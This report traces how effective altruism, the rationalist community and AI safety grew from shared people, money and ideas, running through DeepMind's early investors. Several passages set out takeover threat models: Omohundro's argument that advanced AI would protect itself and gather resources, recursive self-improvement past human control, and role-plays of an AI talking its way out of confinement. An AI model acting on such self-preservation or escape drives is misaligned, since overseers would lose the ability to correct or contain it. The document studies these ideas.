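# Effective altruism and the AI safety community: shared origins, shared networks and the people who disclaim the label

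## Effective altruists, rationalists and AI safety: who they are and what counts as a tie

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and the movement of people who pursue it. The movement took shape between 2009 and 2012, alongside the rationalist community. Rationalists gathered around the website LessWrong and its forerunners to discuss clear reasoning, and they worried early about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People from both groups helped to start, fund and staff much of AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to stop advanced AI from causing serious harm, above all through loss of human control.

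Many of those people now say that they are not effective altruists. The question has also become political. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes senior US defence officials attacking the movement by name. Working out who belongs to it takes care, because the three groups are separate but share people, money and ideas.

### What effective altruists are trying to do

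The closest thing to a standard definition of effective altruism comes from William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded several of the movement's organisations. MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) divides it into an intellectual project of using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and a practical project of acting on the answers. *Information Visualization for Effective Altruism* (Dragicevic, 2022) dates this wording to 2018 and a simpler version for general readers to 2016.

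MacAskill defines "good" in impartial welfarist terms. Welfarist means that only wellbeing counts, so a rare orchid matters only as far as it makes somebody's life better. Impartial means that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. Formally, two worlds with the same finite set of people are equally good if the people in one can be paired one-to-one with people in the other who have exactly the same wellbeing. A world where a child in Leeds is healthy and a child in Lilongwe has malaria is therefore as good as one where their situations are swapped and nothing else differs. MacAskill offers this view as a working assumption that effective altruists may revise.

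The definition of effective altruism imposes no duty on anyone. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% said the definition should not require sacrifice. Ordinary members seem to feel more obliged. Of 1,843 respondents to a 2017 survey, 56.5% thought of effective altruism as a moral duty or obligation and 37.7% as an opportunity, though they could not choose both. The definition also doesn't mention AI, which the movement took up through its habit of comparing problems.

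A *cause area* is a problem that effective altruists compare with others when deciding where to put money and work. Global health, farm animals and AI are the familiar examples. In the first survey of the movement, in 2014, respondents could pick several causes. Of those who responded, 71% supported work on global poverty and 54% supported at least one of three options concerned with the far future, AI and threats to human survival, according to *History of effective altruism*, an article on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

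An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An AI system that permanently escaped human control might pose one. A deep worldwide recession would not, however many people it hurt, because humanity would recover.

*Longtermism* is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters reason that people who live later matter as much as people alive now and could vastly outnumber them, so even a small cut in the chance of extinction might be worth more than a large benefit today. Longtermism leads some people to worry about AI, but many others worry about it without being longtermists, since anyone who expects a disaster within twenty years has reason enough to act for the sake of people already alive. Longtermism did change where effective altruist money went. GiveWell, the movement's best-known charity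 evaluator, funded only global health and development before 2014. By 2022, 34.3% of effective altruist funding went to longtermism and existential risk, according to the EA Forum article.

### The founders and the name

GiveWell predates the Oxford organisations that gave effective altruism its name. Eight friends who worked in finance wanted to know where to donate, but found that charities published little about whether their work succeeded and that private foundations would not share what they knew. In 2007 two of the eight, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, left their jobs, raised $300,000 from former coworkers and began evaluating charities full time, according to GiveWell's *Our Story*. GiveWell later incubated Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November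 2025.

The Oxford side began with calculations by the philosopher Toby Ord. He had been influenced by Peter Singer's 1972 argument that if you would ruin your clothes to pull a drowning child out of a pond, you should also give up luxuries to save children far away. Ord worked out that one charity could cure a person of blindness for about £24, and that a professor who went on living like a student could pay for some 42,000 such cures over a lifetime. In November 2009 Ord, MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, a society whose members promise to give away part of their income. Sixty-four people joined in the first year. In February 2011 MacAskill and Ben Todd quietly started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good.

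Both projects wanted to hire staff, so they needed an umbrella charity. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *About CEA* dates that charity to 2011 and traces the movement's name to its founding. Until then, the people involved had no good word for themselves and usually used the half-joking "super-hardcore do-gooder", MacAskill (2014) recalls in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'*. Seventeen people voted on the charity's name in December 2011 (MacAskill gives the date as the 3rd in one account and the 5th in the other). They chose Centre for Effective Altruism by a clear margin from a shortlist of fifteen that included Rational Altruist Community, Effective Utilitarian Community and Big Visions Network.

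Nobody planned to name a movement. MacAskill thought the idea too abstract to catch on and expected the Centre to be a legal shell that the public would never hear of. Other names stayed in use for a while. In *A Name for a Movement?*, Kaufman (2012) leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving", and did not note until February 2013 that the community seemed to have settled on "Effective Altruism". MacAskill thinks Singer's TED talk, which went online that May, established the term.

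Readers of MacAskill's history pointed out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community, had used the phrase "effective altruism" earlier, in 2007, and that the wiki of SL4, an early mailing list about far-future technology, had a page called "EffectiveAltruism" in January 2003. Yudkowsky declined credit for coining the phrase, and the Oxford vote does seem to have been independent of these earlier uses. Still, some of the Oxford group read LessWrong, and the two communities were aware of each other from the start.

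### What a pledger promises

Giving What We Can's pledge is the most formal commitment the movement has. Its *Pledge to give* commits a signer to donating at least 10% of earnings, for life or until retirement, to "whichever organisations can most effectively use it" to improve the lives of others. Signers choose the organisations. The pledge is not legally binding, and signers can withdraw by filling in a form. By September 2026, 11,222 people from 118 countries had signed, according to Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge*, and another 1,650 had taken a trial version, which lets them choose the percentage and a term of six months to five years.

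The first version of the Giving What We Can pledge committed signers to fighting poverty in developing countries. Around the end of 2014, after much argument, the organisation widened it to include any way of improving lives, so a signer can now keep the pledge by giving to AI safety. The text doesn't mention effective altruism, so someone can sign and keep the pledge without ever using the name.

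### Rationalists and AI safety

Rationalists start from the question of how to think, whereas effective altruists start from how to help. Wikipedia's article *Rationalist community* (2026) describes a movement that formed around a few blogs, chiefly LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, and first became prominent in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members try to avoid cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in judgement. Their common interests include probability, effective altruism, transhumanism (the use of technology to extend human abilities) and the existential risk from AI. The community's boundaries are blurry, and people near them often call themselves "rationalist-adjacent". "EA-adjacent" is the equivalent term for people who are close to effective altruism but do not take the label.

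How the groups relate depends partly on whom you ask. In *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census Request for Comments*, the census's organiser listed AI alignment (the technical work of making AI systems do what people intend) and effective altruism among the "branches and descendants" of LessWrong. Someone who came to effective altruism through Peter Singer's drowning child thought experiment would probably describe its origins differently.

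The overlap is easy to document. The first EA Summit, held over seven days in the Bay Area in 2013, brought together staff of GiveWell, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and worked on the safety of superhuman AI. Singer, Karnofsky and the technology investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn spoke there. The circle was then small enough for one meeting to include a good part of it. According to the EA Forum article, MIRI ranked fourth among respondents' charities in the 2014 survey, behind three that GiveWell recommended. MacAskill lists Nate Soares of MIRI among the people who endorsed the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition of effective altruism.

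AI safety has since become a field with its own employers. Nolan and Forlini report that many effective altruists have gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, out of both hope for AI and fear of it. But an engineer can be hired to test a model for dangerous behaviour without having met an effective altruist or a rationalist, and someone who has paid for malaria nets for twenty years can have no opinion about AI.

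### A movement without a membership list

There is no official way to determine whether someone is an effective altruist. The term "effective altruism" is not trademarked, and anyone may start a project under the name or claim or refuse the label. Some groups in the Nordic countries have paying members who elect their officers, but the movement as a whole does not. The closest thing to a membership list is the public roll in Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers*, which includes Ord and MacAskill among thousands of others, but it lists only donors.

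Estimates of the effective altruism community's size are rough. In 2019 the survey researcher David Moss estimated that there were 2,315 highly engaged effective altruists and between 4,700 and 10,000 people in the whole community. More recent figures are a better guide to the trend than to total size. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* reports that 20 to 25% more people used the centre's programmes in 2025, after moderate declines in 2023 and 2024.

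The EA Survey gives the best picture of who effective altruists are. Its latest round with published demographics, in 2024, had 2,078 respondents, of whom 68.8% were men and 75% were white. The average age was 32.4, up from 27.4 ten years earlier, and over half of the respondents worked full time. About 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25. Politically, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and 4.5% leaned right.

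These figures describe only the people who chose to answer the survey. Rethink Priorities' *Demographics*, which covers an earlier round, lists high non-response as a difficulty, and its researchers suspect that less engaged people are the least likely to respond. A worse problem for this report is that a survey of the effective altruism community will tend to miss anyone who says "I am not an effective altruist", including the company founder who once went to the conferences and the researcher who lives on the movement's grants. The survey can therefore show what self-described effective altruists are like, but very little about how far the movement's influence reaches.

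### Four kinds of tie

Asking what documented links a person has to the movement is more useful than asking whether they are a member. There are four kinds of link, and a person can have any of them without the others.

*Shared belief* is the easiest tie to allege but the hardest to establish. Soares's endorsement of the definition is a clear case because it is on record and concerns effective altruism itself. Fear of AI is a much weaker sign, since people come to it for many different reasons.

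*Taking part* covers signing the pledge, working for one of the organisations, speaking at their events or helping to run them. These acts are well recorded, but some show a stronger tie than others. Attending a conference, for example, doesn't establish that someone agrees with effective altruism. In *Getting Good*, Levov (2026) describes going to an effective altruism conference in New York in October 2025, having spent a walk with friends criticising the drowning-child argument after first hearing it in a talk at a college.

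*Money* counts differently depending on who gave it to whom, and when. A donor to the movement has usually chosen to support it, but someone who accepts its grants may only have needed the funds. Even then, the grant can give the funder influence.

The last kind of tie is *personal relation*, which covers marriage, family, friendship and sharing a house. These ties help explain how people heard of each other's projects and came to trust them, but they are poor evidence of what anyone believes.

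Dana Whitlock, an invented researcher, tests AI models at a small non-profit. She thinks advanced AI could end in human extinction and that donors should follow the evidence. Open Philanthropy pays most of her salary, and her flatmate works at the Centre for Effective Altruism. She has never signed the pledge, been to an effective altruism conference or written on the EA Forum. She is therefore tied to effective altruism by belief, money and a personal relationship, but not by participation. If she told a reporter "I'm not an effective altruist", nobody could prove her wrong, because she can refuse the label. But it would be false to say "I have nothing to do with effective altruism", since her grant agreement shows who funds her work.

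Whitlock's uncle, a retired dentist, signed the pledge in 2012, gives to malaria charities, goes to the conferences and happily calls himself an effective altruist. He has no views on AI. An official who complains about effective altruists in the AI industry means people like Whitlock, though she wouldn't accept the label.

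## The Singularity Institute and the first worries about AI, 2000 to 2014

When the Oxford group voted on the name Centre for Effective Altruism in December 2011, the Singularity Institute was already eleven years old. The worry about superhuman machines dates back to at least 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. For the next 35 years the idea appeared mostly in novels and scattered essays. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* dates the first organisations devoted to the problem to the years after 2000, and notes their close ties to transhumanism.

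### From mailing lists to an institute

In the 1990s many transhumanists, who hoped that technology would overcome ageing and death, met on internet mailing lists. The Extropians, a libertarian circle around Max More, wanted new technology as fast as possible and were often hostile to government. Towards the end of the decade the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others came to see those politics as a liability. They set up rival organisations, such as the World Transhumanist Association, to make transhumanism respectable in universities. Mollie Gleiberman, a severe critic of the effective altruists, traces this break in *Effective Altruism* (2023), written as a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp.

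Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to bring about the Singularity, the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, which he had been writing about since he was seventeen. On 1 January 2000 he sent "The Plan to Singularity" to three of the mailing lists. That July, aged twenty, he founded the Singularity Institute with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel. On its tax forms the institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In 2001 it began work on Flare, a programming language to help build this AI, but gave up on it in 2003.

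In 2002, five years before GiveWell opened, the institute appealed to donors much as GiveWell later would. "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" it asked, in a passage that Gleiberman quotes. It argued that a superhuman AI would deal with cancer, AIDS and world hunger, so paying for one was the cheapest way to help the greatest number of people. But the institute was promising donors the benefits of AI, and hardly mentioned preventing a disaster.

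### Yudkowsky changes his mind

At first Yudkowsky treated friendliness as a precaution. He thought a builder should choose a design known to be friendly over one that might not be, but he didn't know whether a superhuman mind could devote itself to something as worthless as filling the universe with paperclips. He describes how he made up his mind in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008).

The change came while he was writing a science-fiction story about a device that forces events towards a particular outcome without thinking. He already knew that human intelligence and natural selection produce very improbable results. The device was a third example, and he saw that all three steer the future into a narrow range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimisation process. An AI of this kind has a model that links actions to their results and a utility function that scores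 each result, and it takes the action that leads to the best score. It favours human beings only if its utility function does, so a very capable AI would pursue a terrible result as competently as a good one if its function gave that result the best score.

Yudkowsky then looked back at the goal system he had designed in 1997 and concluded that it would "pointlessly wipe out the human species", a flaw he had failed to notice for six years. It would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

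Gleiberman offers the less flattering explanation that transhumanists learned that talk of safety won more support than talk of utopia, and went on promoting the same technologies. But an essay in which the institute's founder calls himself stupid would be an odd way to win support. The essay is still weak evidence about dates, because Yudkowsky wrote it some years later and warns that he isn't sure of the order, or even the year, in which things happened.

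The tax forms suggest that the institute changed direction more slowly than its founder. From 2007 its stated purpose was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI and build a research community. In 2010 it added the aim of improving humanity's chances of surviving new technology. Even the 2013 version, which put research and public warnings first, kept the option of building a superhuman AI "as necessary". Donors in the institute's first decade were therefore funding a project to build AI as well as warnings about it.

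### Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and the Summits

The rationalist community grew partly out of the institute's need to hire programmers. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed extremely bright programmers, and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book about how to think rationally. After the economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on the subject there, now called the Sequences, and used his posts to launch LessWrong in February 2009. That year the institute described LessWrong as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" (SIAI is the institute) and as an introduction to the careful thinking that "optimal philanthropy" requires. In 2010 he began publishing a Harry Potter story with a rationalist hero. Timelines reports that several of the institute's larger donors first heard of the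 institute through the story.

Technology investors funded the institute. It moved from the Atlanta area to the Bay Area in February 2005, and that December Peter Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 in donations. He and his foundation kept giving until 2015. In the winter of 2010 Jaan Tallinn, one of Skype's founding engineers, and Edwin Evans offered to match up to $125,000. These sums were small even then. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803, more than Thiel had offered to match in 2005, to theft by two former employees.

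From 2006 to 2012 the institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a conference that began at Stanford and moved between the Bay Area and New York. It drew investors and scientists who would not have joined a mailing list, and the founders of the AI company DeepMind went to one Summit to look for money. Amy Willey Labenz, who had uncovered the theft as an intern, was executive producer of the Summits from 2010. The institute sold the conference in December 2012 and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) the next month. In some later years Labenz organised EA Global, the main effective altruist conference, which Timelines describes as inheriting some of the Summit's character.

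### How the two communities met

Toby Ord and Bostrom both arrived in Oxford in 2003, and Ord later wrote that he thought Bostrom had introduced him to existential risk on the day they met. By 2004 they were working together. Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study the largest dangers and opportunities facing humanity, and Ord was a researcher there in 2007 when he had the idea for Giving What We Can. Bostrom helped create its first logo. These details come from Gleiberman's other paper, *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (2023), which draws on 4,836 documents, many of them old forum posts.

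Ord credits Jason Matheny with showing him that public health researchers had ways to compare charities by how much good each pound does. In 2006 Matheny was already applying the same kind of reasoning to human extinction, arguing that preventing it was the most cost-effective way to save lives through donations.

Much of the conversation took place on Felicifia, an internet forum for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total wellbeing they produce. Ord suggested the idea of Giving What We Can there in 2007. William MacAskill and the future cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried also posted there, according to the EA Forum's history. In 2011 a discussion on Felicifia produced the name 80,000 Hours, a late replacement for High Impact Careers. Carl Shulman had played the human guard in one of Yudkowsky's role-plays about an AI talking its way out of confinement. In 2007 he set out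 on Felicifia an agenda that Gleiberman calls virtually the same as today's longtermist one.

Nick Beckstead also moved from world poverty to existential risk. In 2010, as a philosophy student at Rutgers University in New Jersey, he helped start the first American chapter of Giving What We Can and spoke to reporters about world poverty. The following year he won an essay contest at Bostrom's institute with an extract from his doctoral work on existential risk.

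The two sides did not always agree. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, but he published his criticism on LessWrong, the rationalists' own website, for readers who by then knew both organisations.

### The argument that carried AI into effective altruism

Bostrom published the central argument in "Astronomical Waste" in 2003. He first argued that if humanity will one day settle the galaxies around ours, doing so one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ extra human lives. A utilitarian might conclude that faster technology matters more than anything else.

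Bostrom drew the opposite lesson, because extinction would destroy the whole future, while delay would lose only a small part of it. If settled space stayed habitable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose one per cent of that time, about as much as the expected loss from a rise of one percentage point in the chance of extinction. No realistic policy could delay technology that long, but a careless one might well add a percentage point of risk. Bostrom wrote that for utilitarians the duty to maximise wellbeing reduces to "Minimize existential risk!"

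This reasoning applies equally to other threats that could end humanity's future, such as an asteroid. But Bostrom thought new technologies were more dangerous than natural disasters, and in another 2003 paper he introduced the example of an AI that makes paperclips to the exclusion of everything else. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. An AI could therefore endanger people without hating them, by using the things they depend on.

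Beckstead's 2013 thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, turned the argument about extinction into a broader case for putting the far future first. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the case about AI in particular and defended Omohundro's point. According to the EA Forum, the thesis got many effective altruists interested in longtermism, and the book got many of them interested in AI safety.

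### What a one-in-a-million cut is worth

The reasoning depends on expected value, which is the size of a benefit multiplied by the probability of getting it. For example, a one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives.

GiveWell calculated that the $187 million it sent to malaria nets and medicine in 2021 saved over 36,000 lives, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*. At that rate, about $5,200 a life, a donor with $10 million would save roughly 1,900 people. If the same money could instead lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it would save an expected 8,000 of the roughly eight billion people now alive. Even a donor who cares only about people living today should then prefer the work on extinction.

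To include future people, the donor must guess how many there might be. In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and MacAskill assume 10²⁴, a figure that the critical essay *Philosophy Against the Present* discusses. One millionth of that is 10¹⁸, or a billion billion lives.

| Use of $10 million | Expected lives saved, counting people alive now | Expected lives saved, counting 10²⁴ future people |
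|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets and medicine | about 1,900 | about 1,900, leaving out descendants |
| Cutting extinction risk by one in a million | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Cutting extinction risk by one in a billion | 8 | 10¹⁵ |

In the bottom row, the two ways of counting give opposite answers. If the money cuts the risk by only one in a billion, malaria nets are much better than extinction work when only people now alive count, but worse by a factor of hundreds of billions when future people count too. Counting only people now alive, extinction work is the better use of this donor's $10 million only if it cuts the risk by more than about one in four million. Nobody knows whether it does. The price in this example is invented, and no one has ever run a trial of extinction prevention.

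### Tiny probabilities and effects nobody can measure

Many people distrust any argument in which a one-in-a-billion chance outweighs 1,900 certain rescues. The same arithmetic could justify giving your wallet to a stranger who promises a large enough reward tomorrow, even if you think the promise is almost certainly false. Researchers at MIRI named this mistake "Pascal's Mugging", after Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

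MIRI's *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015) rejects such reasoning altogether. MIRI believed that an AI catastrophe was highly probable if nobody acted, and would have moved to other projects if it had thought one unlikely. Yudkowsky had written in 2013 that he disclaimed "all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk. Bostrom, too, had to correct a misunderstanding after he told an EA Global audience that each of them had a low probability of making a difference. He meant that any one person was unlikely to save the world, just as one volunteer is unlikely to decide a presidential election, not that the catastrophe was unlikely.

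This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. If the risk is high and work on it can lower it appreciably, the expected benefit to people now alive may be enough to justify a donation, without counting 10²⁴ descendants. The remaining disagreement is about AI. MIRI put no number on its "high probability" and based it mainly on the amount of work going into more capable systems. Gleiberman complains that Bostrom makes critics prove that superhuman AI won't arrive, when he should have to show that it will. In 2003 Bostrom saw no grounds for dismissing the possibility that it would arrive within fifty years. Less than half of that time has passed, and AI has advanced enough to make Gleiberman's complaint harder to defend.

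Measurement is a harder problem. MIT Technology Review objects that longtermist causes are much harder to hold to account than a charity that hands out nets, because nobody can count extinctions that didn't happen. MIRI compared its research to saving each month for a child's education, where no single payment changes much but the total does. Longtermists can also argue that a donor who picks nets to be sure of making a difference is thinking more about their own record than about the people in need. But someone funding AI research has no equivalent of a savings balance to check, and may not even know whether the research helps or harms. For six years, Yudkowsky did not see that his own design would have killed everyone, and a donor who paid to have it built would have funded that catastrophe.

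The number of future people is also uncertain. *The Problem with Longtermism* (2023) questions attempts to put a value on the far future, our ability to affect it, and the idea that creating happy people is good in itself. Anyone who rejects that last idea can stop at the middle column of the table. The philosopher David Thorstad, a guest on the podcast episode *Evidence, Uncertainty, and Existential Risk*, wrote "Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk".

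The figure of 10²⁴ assumes that people who survive the present danger will go on surviving for a very long time. Suppose instead that every century brings a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Humanity would then last about ten more centuries on average. With ten billion births a century, that makes 10¹¹ future people, and a one-in-a-million cut in today's risk would save 100,000 of them on average. That is still more than the malaria nets would save, but it is ten trillion times smaller than the figure in the table. The best case for longtermism therefore depends on the future being very safe once the present danger has passed.

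### Did the movement drift towards AI, or start there?

The usual history is that effective altruists started with malaria nets and later turned to the dangers of AI. *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, an essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, calls longtermism an outgrowth of a programme that originally dealt with poverty and factory farming. MacAskill has described his own path in much the same way, writing in 2022 that the idea of helping unknown future people had initially left him cold.

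Gleiberman thinks this history is wrong. She says two movements shared one name from the beginning, a public one about giving to the global poor and a core one about AI and existential risk, and that the most promising recruits were gradually led into the core. Phrases such as "doing good" suited both, because a newcomer could take them to mean malaria nets while an insider meant AI.

Her best evidence is what people wrote to each other. In 2011 a high-school student wrote on Felicifia that the group soon to be called 80,000 Hours always talked about saving lives. A user called Utilitymonster, who claimed to be a leader of Giving What We Can, replied that this was exactly the right public face for the group, which should "let hardcore members hear about x-risk" (existential risk). Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the other parts of effective altruism mattered to him only because they drew people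 into "the actual plot". In 2015 Scott Alexander, author of the popular rationalist blog Slate Star Codex, agreed that supporters of AI charities should be "kind of quiet about it" in public. Some members did feel misled. Jan Kulveit joined in 2016 and was happy to find that the core cared about the far future. But he said in 2018 that the gap between what newcomers heard and what insiders believed had reminded him a little of a conspiracy or a church.

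Gleiberman is right about the dates. Ord, Beckstead and Shulman were all thinking about existential risk before effective altruism had its name, so the billionaires cannot have introduced the idea. Even MIT Technology Review, which describes longtermism as moving from the fringes to the fore, counts Bostrom's work and MIRI's early research among the movement's origins. The quotations also show that several influential people wanted to keep AI out of the movement's public presentation.

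This evidence doesn't show that the whole movement was a front, which is roughly what Gleiberman means by calling it a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". GiveWell had its own founders and its own reasons for existing, and Karnofsky turned the Singularity Institute down. Utilitymonster, whose real name Gleiberman does not give, estimated that 10 to 15% of Giving What We Can's ordinary members were interested in existential risk, so most had joined to fight poverty. Insiders also disagreed about keeping quiet. Rob Bensinger of MIRI doubted in 2016 that malaria nets were the right public face for the movement, and the blogger Ozy Brennan told effective altruists in 2017 to say plainly which cause they thought best.

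This was hardly secret, since its supporters discussed it on open forums and more than half of the respondents to the 2014 survey already backed a cause of this kind. Peter Singer discussed MIRI's case in the last chapter of a 2015 book for general readers, although he presented it as one of the more remote topics of philosophical conversation. Opinion also shifted, with 22% of effective altruists saying in the 2019 survey that they had switched to long-term causes after joining. Most likely, a small group in Oxford and the Bay Area cared about AI from the start, and most of the members and money followed later. Gleiberman herself has no doubt that the people involved sincerely believe they are doing good.

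### The TESCREAL debate

Two other critics, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, coined the word TESCREAL in 2023, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru runs. The word stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task, is rooted in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices are still widespread among the people building it, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps those people escape accountability. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because those can be tested for safety.

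The word is still used. Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro, in *Whose Safety?* (2026), build on the theory to explain why AI safety researchers pay so little attention to racism. They used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found 2,182 about safety. Eight of those mentioned race, and 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics.

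The gap comes partly from how Silva and Oduro sorted the papers. They put each paper into a single category and defined AI ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, so most papers about racism would have counted as AI ethics whatever their authors thought about safety. Even a real gap would not show that eugenics caused it. Researchers might leave racism out because their funders ask for something else, or because another field already studies it.

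Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* questions whether the label is informative. Effective altruists founded the magazine, so it is not a neutral source, but the question is fair. The article treats cosmism as nearly a synonym for Extropianism, in which case the acronym counts one belief twice. The label also covers people who want opposite things, such as an Extropian who wants superhuman AI as soon as possible and a rationalist who thinks that building it would kill everyone.

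The historical part of the claim is much easier to defend. Yudkowsky and Bostrom were transhumanists before they were known for their warnings about AI, and the Singularity Institute grew out of transhumanist mailing lists. But this history doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous, and people can share the worry without sharing the transhumanists' other opinions. Someone who took up AI safety after reading *Superintelligence* in 2014 may never have heard of the Extropians.

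## DeepMind: founders and investors from the same circle

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, was the first large AI company with roots among the people around the Singularity Institute. Shane Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010. Legg was the founder who knew that circle, though he didn't know all of its history. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, Despres asked him which extropian values he preferred, and Legg replied that he didn't know much about extropians.

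### How Legg came to AI risk

Around 2000, while working as a software engineer, Legg read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. He concluded that there was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, and told TIME in 2023 that he hadn't changed his mind. In 2003 he began a doctorate in AI in Lugano, Switzerland. Legg described a superintelligent machine as one that can achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and his thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence", defined this mathematically. The definition doesn't specify which goals, so a machine could meet it while pursuing terrible ones.

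Legg had some links with the Singularity Institute but was not an employee. He won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize. He also popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) with his former boss Ben Goertzel, who was once the institute's director of research, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ben Goertzel* (2020).

In 2011, when DeepMind was about a year old, a LessWrong user emailed AI experts a list of questions about AI's dangers. Legg called AI "my number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely human extinction was if someone built AI badly, he put the chance of it happening within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

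Legg disagreed that researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build it. He thought that nobody yet knew how a human-level AI would work, so abstract analysis of its safety would be very shaky. This is a reason to build AI and study its safety together, which is roughly what DeepMind set out to do. Legg also thought human-level AI would be getting close once a machine could learn a very wide range of games from what it perceived and transfer its understanding between them. DeepMind spent its first years teaching software to play Atari games.

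Legg therefore knew about the risk before he went into business, but he was not a convert to the institute's programme. He told Despres he would like to contribute to AI safety but was "not expecting much", because the problem was so hard. In the same interview he said he would love to invent a powerful AGI before he died and have it make the world a much better place.

### The introduction to Peter Thiel

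Legg met Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where both were researchers. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and had run a video game studio. Writing rules for game characters convinced him that such rules would never produce powerful AI, so he turned to neuroscience to study how the brain produces intelligence. Suleyman, a progressive activist, was a childhood friend of Hassabis. Neither Hassabis nor Suleyman came to AI through the Singularity Institute.

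Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind and Hassabis, describes how the founders looked for money. According to *Book Review*, a 2026 essay on the blog Millicosm that retells Mallaby's account, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Thiel had been donating to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute since 2005.

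Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about how the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, two pieces of equal value. According to Business Insider, which draws on reporting by the *New York Times*, Thiel agreed to see all three founders the next day and later made DeepMind's first significant investment, about $2.25 million.

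The founders also looked for money outside this circle. In 2010 Hassabis and Suleyman pitched to the angel investor David Gammon, who told them that they must also persuade his wife and three sons. They agreed because they were desperate for cash, according to Blockworks' account of Mallaby's book. Yudkowsky's introduction therefore probably mattered a good deal, but nobody can say whether DeepMind would have failed without it.

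### Why Jaan Tallinn invested

Jaan Tallinn told Edge that he sold his Skype shares to eBay in September 2005, although some press accounts date the sale to 2009. Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias then persuaded him that AI was dangerous. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, a conversation at EA Global, he said that the main argument was recursive self-improvement. An AI that is good at designing AI could build a better version of itself, which could build a still better one, and so on until it was far beyond human control. Tallinn said that he still took the argument seriously.

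Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) records a phone call and follow-up emails in which Tallinn explained his thinking at the time. GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky wanted to know whether the Singularity Institute was worth funding, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the call. Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. He compared humanity to a patient with a terminal disease, who should look for a cure even if the time isn't ideal. Amodei doubted this account and said there might be no bomb to defuse, or that the obvious way to defuse it might set it off.

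Karnofsky complained that the institute's staff had few technical accomplishments and suggested they should be able to produce something commercially useful along the way. Tallinn answered that selling products was an obvious tactic for a commercial AGI start-up. He wanted many more safety-conscious research groups, "be they commercial or not", and knew of two to five such groups.

Tallinn's fund invested in DeepMind's second and third rounds, but not its first, and ended up with about 1% of the company. He also served as an investor director, according to SCAI's short biography, *Jaan Tallinn*. The role gave him more access than the size of his stake would suggest, but nothing close to control.

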